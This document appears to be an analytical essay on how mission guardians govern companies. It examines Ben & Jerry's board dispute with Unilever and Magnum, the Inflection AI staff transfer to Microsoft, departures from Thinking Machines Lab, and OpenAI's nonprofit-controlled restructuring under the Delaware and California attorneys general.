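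The directors won concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond cooperative, and in 2023 it set that commitment at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The promises were worth at least $25 million in total. Fried and Reiter count this as money that the directors extracted through their power to obstruct.

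Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked posts about Israel. They later added that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring them. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. A year later the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, while the new owner said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

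That new owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off as a separate listed company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It then required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors refused and resigned. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left on the board. The 2000 agreements did not let the owner dismiss the directors, but Magnum got the same result by changing who was eligible to serve.

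### The lawsuit in 2026

Whether Magnum was allowed to do this is still in dispute. On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Two claims over missed payments survived in full, and the directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

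Judge Castel ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his admission that the board's authority is "in tension with" the limits on the directors' power to sue. The merger agreement entitles Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches, but the owner holds every corporate power that the contracts do not give to the board. On Castel's reading, the directors would apparently need the owner's cooperation to enforce Ben & Jerry's rights against the owner, which is a serious weakness in the arrangement.

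Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). It also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, and a spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

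In counterclaims on 4 September, Magnum accused Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties, appointing friends to the board and steering about $350,000 of foundation money to the Oakland Institute (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal's lawyer called the accusations a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. Mittal is also suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in San Francisco.

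### Guardians who do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. A company can pay managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity on which to base a guardian's pay. Founders, investors and employees with equity also press the guardian to give way.

Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but think the same freedom can produce the opposite failure. Investors cannot dismiss a guardian who picks an expensive fight, and the guardian loses no money if the fight achieves nothing. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They cite Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever lost billions in market value and Zinger can now sell the ice cream permanently. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, after which some of its most safety-minded researchers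 left to start possible competitors.

The evidence that investors were harmed is weaker than it looks. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and the *Business Insider* headline that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention Jope's departure, but a Reuters headline in their footnotes links it to a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. The directors' decision did clearly lead to lawsuits, divestments and political criticism. Fried and Reiter say the spin-off shields Unilever from any further harm, but Unilever kept just under 20 percent of Magnum and would share in its losses.

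Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger on the mission, at least on the licence. The directors wanted the ice cream out of the territories but made its presence there permanent. The licence was only one part of their mission, though. The directors say they also saved a factory, and they won money for Palestinian farmers, although they are still suing over some of it. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding, in which case the directors did much of what they set out to do.

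Cohen instead accuses the owner, Magnum, of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). Magnum replies that the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice".

The sample is also tiny. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. If each company had an even chance of a crisis, both would still have one a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its open conflict, and OpenAI's crisis came about four years after it first took investors. Two crises in 25 company-years is a rate of 8 percent a year, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well elsewhere for a while, or even indefinitely.

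Fried also discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration that arose from one of the disputes the paper covers, but doesn't say which dispute or for which side. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the paper's account of events against other sources. The paper's description of Mittal as "anti-Israel" is closer to Unilever's position than to hers.

Divided authority may explain the failure at Ben & Jerry's just as well as the directors' lack of accountability does. The directors could announce the end of a licence but did not control the assets, the staff or the company's website. OpenAI's directors had full legal control but lost because employees threatened to leave. Clearer boundaries of authority might have prevented the crisis at Ben & Jerry's but would not have prevented the one at OpenAI.

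Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's investors can, though they admit that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. Much could have been lost this way at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever was the only shareholder. With that power, Unilever could have dismissed the directors in 2021, but it could also have dismissed them in 2008 for defending the Waterbury factory.

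### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Self-appointed controllers have caused much less trouble where their purpose depends on profit. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The trust supports a school, and Fried and Reiter describe the trustees' sole duty as keeping money flowing to it. The trustees would violate that duty if they let Hershey's directors sacrifice profit for another cause. They can still steer the company towards their own preferences, so their interests do not fully match those of other shareholders.

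The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug company's shareholder-elected directors. One of its purposes is to give the business a stable base. It does this largely by keeping control, which deters takeovers and activist hedge funds. Its other purposes are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which need steady dividends. Fried and Reiter, citing work by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen on foundation-owned firms, describe Novo Nordisk as one of many successful Danish companies controlled this way.

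These companies suggest that self-appointment can work when guardians and investors both want the business to make money. An AI company that copied them could protect itself from hostile bidders for decades, but its guardians would have little reason to hold back a profitable but dangerous product, since the profits would pay for their good works.

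## Inflection AI, 2024: a public benefit corporation loses its staff to Microsoft

Protection from hostile bidders only works against a buyer who wants the shares. In March 2024 Microsoft got most of what was valuable at Inflection AI, a Californian chatbot developer, without buying the company. Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and paid to license Inflection's technology. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation had no visible effect on the outcome.

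### A well-funded company without a business model

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a kind and supportive companion. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote that they had chosen to form a public benefit corporation because conversational AI called for a "safety-first approach", and they described this choice of form as "a modest step in the right direction". The company's stated purpose was to use AI to "improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and spreading the benefits widely.

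In June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced a $1.3 billion funding round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia. An earlier round had raised $225 million. Investors now valued the company at $4 billion. Microsoft had invested in both rounds, lent Inflection more money, and competed with it through its own chatbot, Copilot. Hoffman sat on both companies' boards.

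Pi never attracted enough users. Suleyman admitted that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024). Inflection's staff, unlike OpenAI's a few months earlier, had no booming company to protect, and there is no sign of a quarrel over safety. The case is therefore weak evidence of amoral drift, but it clearly shows how a company with a public mission can lose the people carrying out that mission.

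### What Microsoft paid for

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal. Its published decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), sets out the terms with the prices blacked out. Reporters obtained several of the prices from people involved.

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and most of the 70 accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
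- Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use it and license it to others.
- Inflection and its equity holders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. Bloomberg put the price of this waiver at around $30 million, and Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* put it at $33 million.
- Microsoft enlarged its line of credit to Inflection, loosened the conditions on it, and lent back some of the engineers for a transition period.

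First-round investors were due $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, and second-round investors $1.10, according to a source quoted by Fast Company. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer, among others, at the $1.50 rate.

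The reported figures are hard to reconcile. Paying all investors at those rates would cost about $1.77 billion, but Inflection expected to spend only $380 million buying back equity. That would cover the first round, at roughly $338 million, and very little of the second. Perhaps Microsoft and other large second-round investors kept their shares, or Inflection paid some investors from cash it had not yet spent.

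Inflection kept Pi, its models and its brand. Hoffman stayed as a director, and Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, became chief executive. The company turned from consumers to business customers. It had more computing capacity than it needed, so it tried to offload some and asked its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, for a partial refund. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi. None of this obviously breached the charter, since a company that sells AI software to businesses can plausibly say that it improves productivity.

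### Who could have refused

A PBC's balancing duty applies only to decisions its directors make on the company's behalf, so an engineer who resigns has no such duty. Senior officers, however, owe the company loyalty while they work there, and a chief executive who recruits colleagues for a rival may breach that duty. Inflection could have sued over such a breach, but it waived any claim against Microsoft over the hiring.

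The directors did have to decide whether to sell the licence and the waiver. By then they could only take about $650 million and rebuild with new staff, or refuse the money and risk losing the staff anyway. If Delaware law applied, either choice would probably have satisfied the balancing duty. Any vote by Hoffman might have been open to challenge because he sat on Microsoft's board, but only large stockholders could have brought the case, and the deal was paying many of them.

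Unequal voting stock would have helped even less, since Microsoft needed neither a merger nor a board seat. Founders usually hold the shares with more votes, and two of Inflection's founders were leaving for Microsoft.

A trust with the power to elect the board could have done the most, by choosing directors who would refuse Microsoft's money. Without the waiver and the licence, Microsoft might have hired fewer people or given up. The CMA found that Microsoft's job offers were conditional on the waiver, and Microsoft told the authority that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. But refusal would have left the trust overseeing a company with an unprofitable product and staff who wanted to leave. The company's remaining assets would also have lost value quickly because, as the CMA observed, AI technology soon becomes obsolete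 unless a skilled team keeps developing it.

A takeover would have required consent from more people. Delaware's usual rules for a merger and for a deal like Microsoft's compare as follows.

| | Merger | Hiring and a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Must approve the merger | Must approve the licence and any waiver, but have no say over resignations |
| Shareholders | A majority of the voting stock must approve | Normally have no vote |
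| Employees | Come with the company, unless they quit | Each accepts or declines an offer |
| Debts and charter | The buyer gets a company that still has them | Stay with the old company |

Delaware also requires a shareholder vote when a company sells substantially all its assets. A non-exclusive licence is unlikely to count as such a sale, because the company still owns everything it owned before. Inflection's equity holders had some leverage because Microsoft wanted them to sign the waiver, but Microsoft chose to pay for that waiver and could have done without it if it had been willing to risk a lawsuit.

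This route can also be cheaper than an acquisition. A source told Fast Company that the whole deal, including pay for the new employees, was probably worth more than $1 billion, which may be as little as a quarter of Inflection's last valuation. That comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the valuation was nine months old and Pi had disappointed since. Buying the company would also have meant paying for a second chatbot, Pi's users and another trademark, which Microsoft told the CMA it had no use for.

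### Thinking Machines Lab

Inflection is a poor test of founder control because its founders left, and Thinking Machines Lab is a better one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in November 2023, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, also as a benefit corporation. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

While Murati was still negotiating that round, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the terms would give her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes against four, so she could not lose a board vote. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, relayed the report and added that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. The final terms may have differed.

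Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. Three more members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI on 14 January 2026. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired them, wrote that the move had "been in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). The next day, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI.

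The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. On either account, Murati had no power to make Zoph or the others stay.

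A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the company's product plans and suggested that Simo may have wanted to damage its fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs struggle to get enough computing power. These explanations rest on one anonymous source and some informed guesswork, but none of them involves anything that shareholders or directors vote on.

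Thinking Machines Lab survived. Metz had moved again by August, to Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relayed a report of talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion. In November Statsenko (2026), of the Russian business site RB.RU, put the likely valuation at $40 billion, although a third of the team had left. Founder control may have helped by preventing investors from forcing Murati to sell. It protected her position and the company's independence, which have some value to a mission, but it did not stop staff from leaving.

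Some investors even find the possibility of a mass hiring reassuring. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that a backer of Murati could expect Microsoft to hire the team for "one or two billion" if all else failed. That would be enough to cover the liquidation preference, which is investors' right to get their money back before ordinary stockholders receive anything. Such investors can accept a founder who fully controls the board, because the deal they are counting on depends more on the staff's consent than on the board's.

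### Ways of slowing a mass departure

**Merger review.** Microsoft argued to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that there was no merger to review, because people had resigned one by one, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned its products. British law defines a merger as two "enterprises" ceasing to be distinct, and an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, whatever legal entity carries them on. The CMA considered whether Microsoft had got more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, and decided that it had. The team arrived with shared know-how, established projects and ways of working, and carried on developing consumer AI inside Microsoft. In the CMA's view, a team with the relevant know-how could count as an enterprise even without a licence.

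The CMA then cleared the deal in September 2024, more than five months after the staff had moved. Microsoft and OpenAI, which the CMA counted together, already received most British web traffic to chatbots, and Inflection added no more than five percentage points to their share. Competitors did not see Pi as much of a threat.

Merger review gives the least protection to the missions of small, struggling companies, because authorities assess whether customers would lose a useful competitor. These are also the companies whose staff are easiest to hire away. A mass hiring is also hard to undo, because an authority might cancel a licence but cannot send the engineers back. Requiring approval in advance would solve that problem, but staff at a failing company would have to wait months for permission to take new jobs while their employer ran out of money.

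Non-compete clauses forbid an employee to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. They are void in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, under a rule that dates from 1872 and is now Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Since 2024 the state has also forbidden employers to put such clauses in contracts. A company can still sue a former employee who takes trade secrets, but not one who takes only skill and experience. The law makes an exception for people who sell a business. Inflection therefore could not have made its founders promise not to join Microsoft, but if Microsoft had bought the company, it could have made them promise not to compete with it.

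Even if California changed its law to allow non-competes, using them to protect a mission would have major drawbacks. They weaken workers' bargaining power over pay and make it harder for everyone to leave, including researchers who think their employer is reckless. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and an enforceable non-compete could have kept them there or out of the industry.

A company can legally make leaving more expensive by lengthening its vesting schedule. A hypothetical researcher with an $8 million grant that vests evenly would lose $4 million by leaving after two years on a four-year schedule, and $6 million on an eight-year one. A rival that hired 60 such researchers and replaced what they lost would pay $120 million more under the longer schedule, which is less than a fifth of what Microsoft paid Inflection in cash. That extra expense would slow down a start-up with little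 money but probably not Microsoft, which took Suleyman's Inflection equity into account when it set his pay.

Competitors are shortening the wait instead. According to Kahn and Goldman, Google and Meta have offered researchers stock that they can sometimes turn into cash within months. A company that lengthened its own vesting would have to pay more to recruit, or settle for less sought-after people. Its employees would also forfeit more if the company dismissed them, and they would remain superstakeholders for more years.

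## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: restructuring under investors and attorneys general

In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's investors still had no power to choose its directors, but they could decide how much more money to give it. OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars, and investors wanted ordinary equity with no limit on their profits. OpenAI's leaders proposed to go further and release the business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California blocked that part of the plan and allowed the rest.

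### A $20 billion condition

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set the clearest terms. At the end of March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion, up from $157 billion in October 2024. SoftBank and its co-investors paid the first $10 billion in April. Under SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or, in some circumstances, early 2026), and $10 billion if it did not. The waterfall was the order in which OpenAI would pay out its profits, including the caps on what investors and employees could receive. A recapitalization would replace the existing claims on the company with new ones.

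Keeping the old structure would therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion. SoftBank could impose that cost without a board seat or a vote. OpenAI's directors could have refused, but they would then have had to raise the money elsewhere, probably from investors who also objected to the caps.

Fried and Reiter think SoftBank's condition was at least part of the reason for the restructuring. It can't have been the original reason, because Delaware's attorney general began reviewing OpenAI's conversion plans on 9 October 2024, almost six months before SoftBank agreed to its terms. More likely, the condition gave OpenAI a deadline to do something it already wanted to do. The deadline also helped the attorneys general, since a lawsuit could have cost OpenAI $20 billion just by lasting into 2026.

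SoftBank's published condition was about dividing profits. It did not require the nonprofit to give up control, so OpenAI was able to satisfy both SoftBank and the attorneys general in October 2025. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, the group made its final payment on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11 percent.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

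In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) without a profit cap. The nonprofit would exchange its control and other assets for shares, then run separate charitable projects as a large but non-controlling shareholder. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more money.

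Opponents could not vote on the plan, so they appealed to officials who could block it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets. Another group published the letter "Not For Private Gain", which argued, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, that the restructuring was illegal and would remove safeguards held by the nonprofit and the attorneys general.

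In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control but kept its plan to remove the cap on investor returns. It told employees that it had changed course after talking to "civic leaders" and the offices of the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable mission.

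The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. Jennings had a political interest in taking credit, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to give it to her, so the agreement between their accounts is fairly good evidence that the officials caused the reversal.

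The attorneys general had power over the restructuring because OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. xAI was never a nonprofit, so its shareholders could end its benefit corporation status without asking any public official.

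### Who owns the company and who runs it

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held 47 percent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it a right to further shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a set level.

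Whether the Foundation gained from losing the profit caps depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive only what was left after the first $275 billion or so of profit. Its 26 percent stake now gives it a share from the first dollar. Ignoring the warrant, later share issues and the annual increase in Microsoft's target, the Foundation does better under the new terms until total profits reach about $372 billion, and worse after that. It loses most if AI makes OpenAI's owners extraordinarily rich, which is the possibility OpenAI designed the caps for. If profits reached $1 trillion, for example, the Foundation's share would be $260 billion, compared with $725 billion under the old terms.

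Issuing new stock reduces the Foundation's share of profits but not its control. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, and even one Class N share carries a majority of the votes for directors. It appoints every director of the PBC and can remove any of them. The other stockholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of their votes, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft's stake in October 2025 was large enough to block such a removal. Fried and Reiter conclude that the other stockholders' removal power has "little bite", because the Foundation could replace a removed director with anyone it chose.

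The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as the old nonprofit's directors did. At the recapitalisation there were eight, including Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, and seven of them also made up the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI said this overlap would "avoid fragmented governance", but promised that within a year at least one more existing director would serve only on the Foundation's board. If only one did and the board stayed at eight, six of the Foundation's directors would still sit on the PBC board they were responsible for overseeing.

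### What the safety committee can block

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer before releasing it, or halt the release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Kolter may not join the PBC's board while he chairs the committee, but he can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

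The PBC's charter strengthens the committee's position. On safety and security, it replaces the usual balancing duty with a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. It also protects directors from liability for following this rule. Investors would therefore have little chance of winning a lawsuit over lost profits if the committee blocked a model that would have earned billions.

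For decisions unrelated to safety or security, such as the price of a subscription, the directors return to ordinary balancing. The boundary will not always be obvious, and Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise some safety question, which would give directors a reason to apply the stricter rule often. The committee's practical power also depends on whether its members learn of a problem early enough and are willing to delay a product that other directors want to sell.

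Critics noticed that OpenAI had removed a reference to safety from its mission, which had previously referred to building AGI that is "safe and benefits all of humanity". The PBC's charter promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but says only that the company "may" support efforts to develop it safely. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said the change was "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The charter's rule for directors probably matters more than this change in wording.

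### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to the recapitalisation after OpenAI made a series of commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained many of the same commitments, and some additional ones, in a signed agreement with the nonprofit.

| Commitment | How it is protected |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | The Foundation must consent to any charter change that removes this right, and must give California 21 days' notice first. Its board may also choose to give up its Class N stock. |
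| The PBC keeps the Foundation's mission | The Foundation must approve any change and give California 21 days' notice. |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the PBC's charter. |
| The safety committee can halt releases | The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract and give California a copy. California gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. |
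| At least two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board | OpenAI had one year to comply. |
| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | The promise is in the California agreement and goes further than Delaware's statute. |
| The PBC gives the Foundation access to its research, models and staff | If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. |
| Both headquarters stay in California | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a move. |

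California's agreement is easier to enforce than most corporate promises. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but needs the other's written consent to end the agreement. The 21 days begin only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires to review a change. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC four times a year.

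But a right to notice is weaker than a veto. If the Foundation decided to give up control, the attorney general would have three weeks to respond, and might then have to persuade a court that the decision breached the Foundation's charitable duties or the agreement. The agreement sets no fixed penalty for breaking its terms.

Delaware's position is less clear from what Jennings has published. She made the commitments a condition of not objecting, and OpenAI must tell her in advance about significant governance changes. If OpenAI broke the commitments, she could use her existing power to act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general could apparently also intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, directors who ignored the mission.

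The Foundation could try to enforce the PBC directors' balancing duties in court, since it owns more than enough stock to sue. But with the boards as they stood in October 2025, its directors would have had to authorize a suit against themselves.

State officials also have their own interests. Asianet Newsable, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Altman spoke to Bonta about two weeks before the announcement and assured him that OpenAI would stay and grow in California, which reportedly helped to win approval. The agreement mentions jobs and tax revenue before the safety committee. Bonta also secured real powers for the nonprofit, so it would be unfair to conclude that he traded the mission for jobs. But a future attorney general might hesitate to sue a large employer that could threaten to leave.

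### Does the nonprofit really control OpenAI?

Supporters of the agreements can point to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with shares but no control. Less than a year later, the nonprofit had the right to choose every director and a committee that could stop a product. Senator Chris Coons, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete. In the supporters' view, public enforcement preserved the mission's legal force when investors and managers both had reasons to weaken it.

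Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and advocates in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* likewise described the nonprofit as only nominally in charge.

Weissman overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. But how that ended gives the current directors a strong reason to avoid another confrontation.

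Fried, by contrast, told Gioino that the present directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, so they or their successors could again endanger the company. He does not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, and he says that Altman selected the current board. The claim about Altman is slightly overstated, because D'Angelo was on the board before the crisis and voted to dismiss him.

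Weissman and Fried could both be right, because the Foundation has extensive legal powers but its directors may not want to use them. Overlapping boards make such reluctance more likely, since a director who has approved a product for the PBC is poorly placed to object to it for the Foundation. OpenAI requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, but the PBC's compliance officer helps provide it.

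Members of a separate board would know less about the business and might depend on Altman for information, as the directors did in 2023. Kolter's position is a sensible compromise, since he attends the PBC's meetings without sharing responsibility for its profits. The arrangement would be more convincing if most of the Foundation's directors were in the same position.

Better evidence would come from the safety committee's decisions. If it delayed an important model against the wishes of OpenAI's executives and the delay held, it would be hard to argue that its power is nominal. A long record without a refusal would be harder to interpret, because executives might be changing their plans in advance to avoid one.

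### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose through a private lawsuit in 2024. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit, and by then he also owned a competitor, xAI. A competitor ordinarily has no right to interfere in how a rival governs itself, but Musk could sue as a former donor.

Musk's two main claims were that OpenAI had misused assets given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had unfairly profited at the charity's expense (unjust enrichment). He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from defendants including Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum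 and selling its Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury took less than two hours (WMOT, 2026). Musk had three years to bring the case, and the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed both claims.

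The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the verdict form covered only the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult, since appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The judge said the time limit depended on a question of fact and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury (Fortune, 2026).

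Time limits on lawsuits make amoral drift particularly hard to stop, because a company can abandon its purpose in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting for clearer evidence may mean missing the deadline. Musk's motives were also mixed, since the remedies he wanted would have badly damaged a rival to his own company. The attorneys general are better placed to act for the public because they receive notice of major changes in advance and don't need to have donated anything.

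### Pressures that remain

OpenAI's new structure strongly protects the company against shareholders who want to take control. Even if an investor bought all the publicly available shares, the Foundation would still choose the directors, so the hostile takeover that Hart and Zingales describe would not work. The charter also protects directors from investors who object to the cost of safety.

This arrangement does much less about investors who refuse to provide more money. OpenAI met SoftBank's condition, and another investor could attach one to the next round. The attorneys general can limit what OpenAI offers in return, particularly any further reduction in the Foundation's control. They have no similar power over many smaller concessions, such as launching products sooner or spending less on research with no commercial use.

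The agreements do not restrain employees either. Staff could still threaten to leave if the safety committee blocked an important model, as they threatened to when the board dismissed Altman. The end of the profit cap may strengthen their motive, because it removed a limit, though a generous one, on employees' profits.

Altman's influence is harder to judge. The California agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent of management, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. The Foundation could legally dismiss him at any time, but its directors would first have to consider that when the board dismissed him in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit and he was reinstated within days.

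### The delayed stock market listing

A stock market listing would give OpenAI another source of capital. In June 2026 the company confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), which would be its first sale of shares to the public. It said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Three weeks later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, relayed reports that Altman was considering a delay in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation.

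Altman gave a different reason in September. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He ruled out a listing in 2026 and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His concern may have been sincere, but OpenAI was reportedly considering the delay months earlier.

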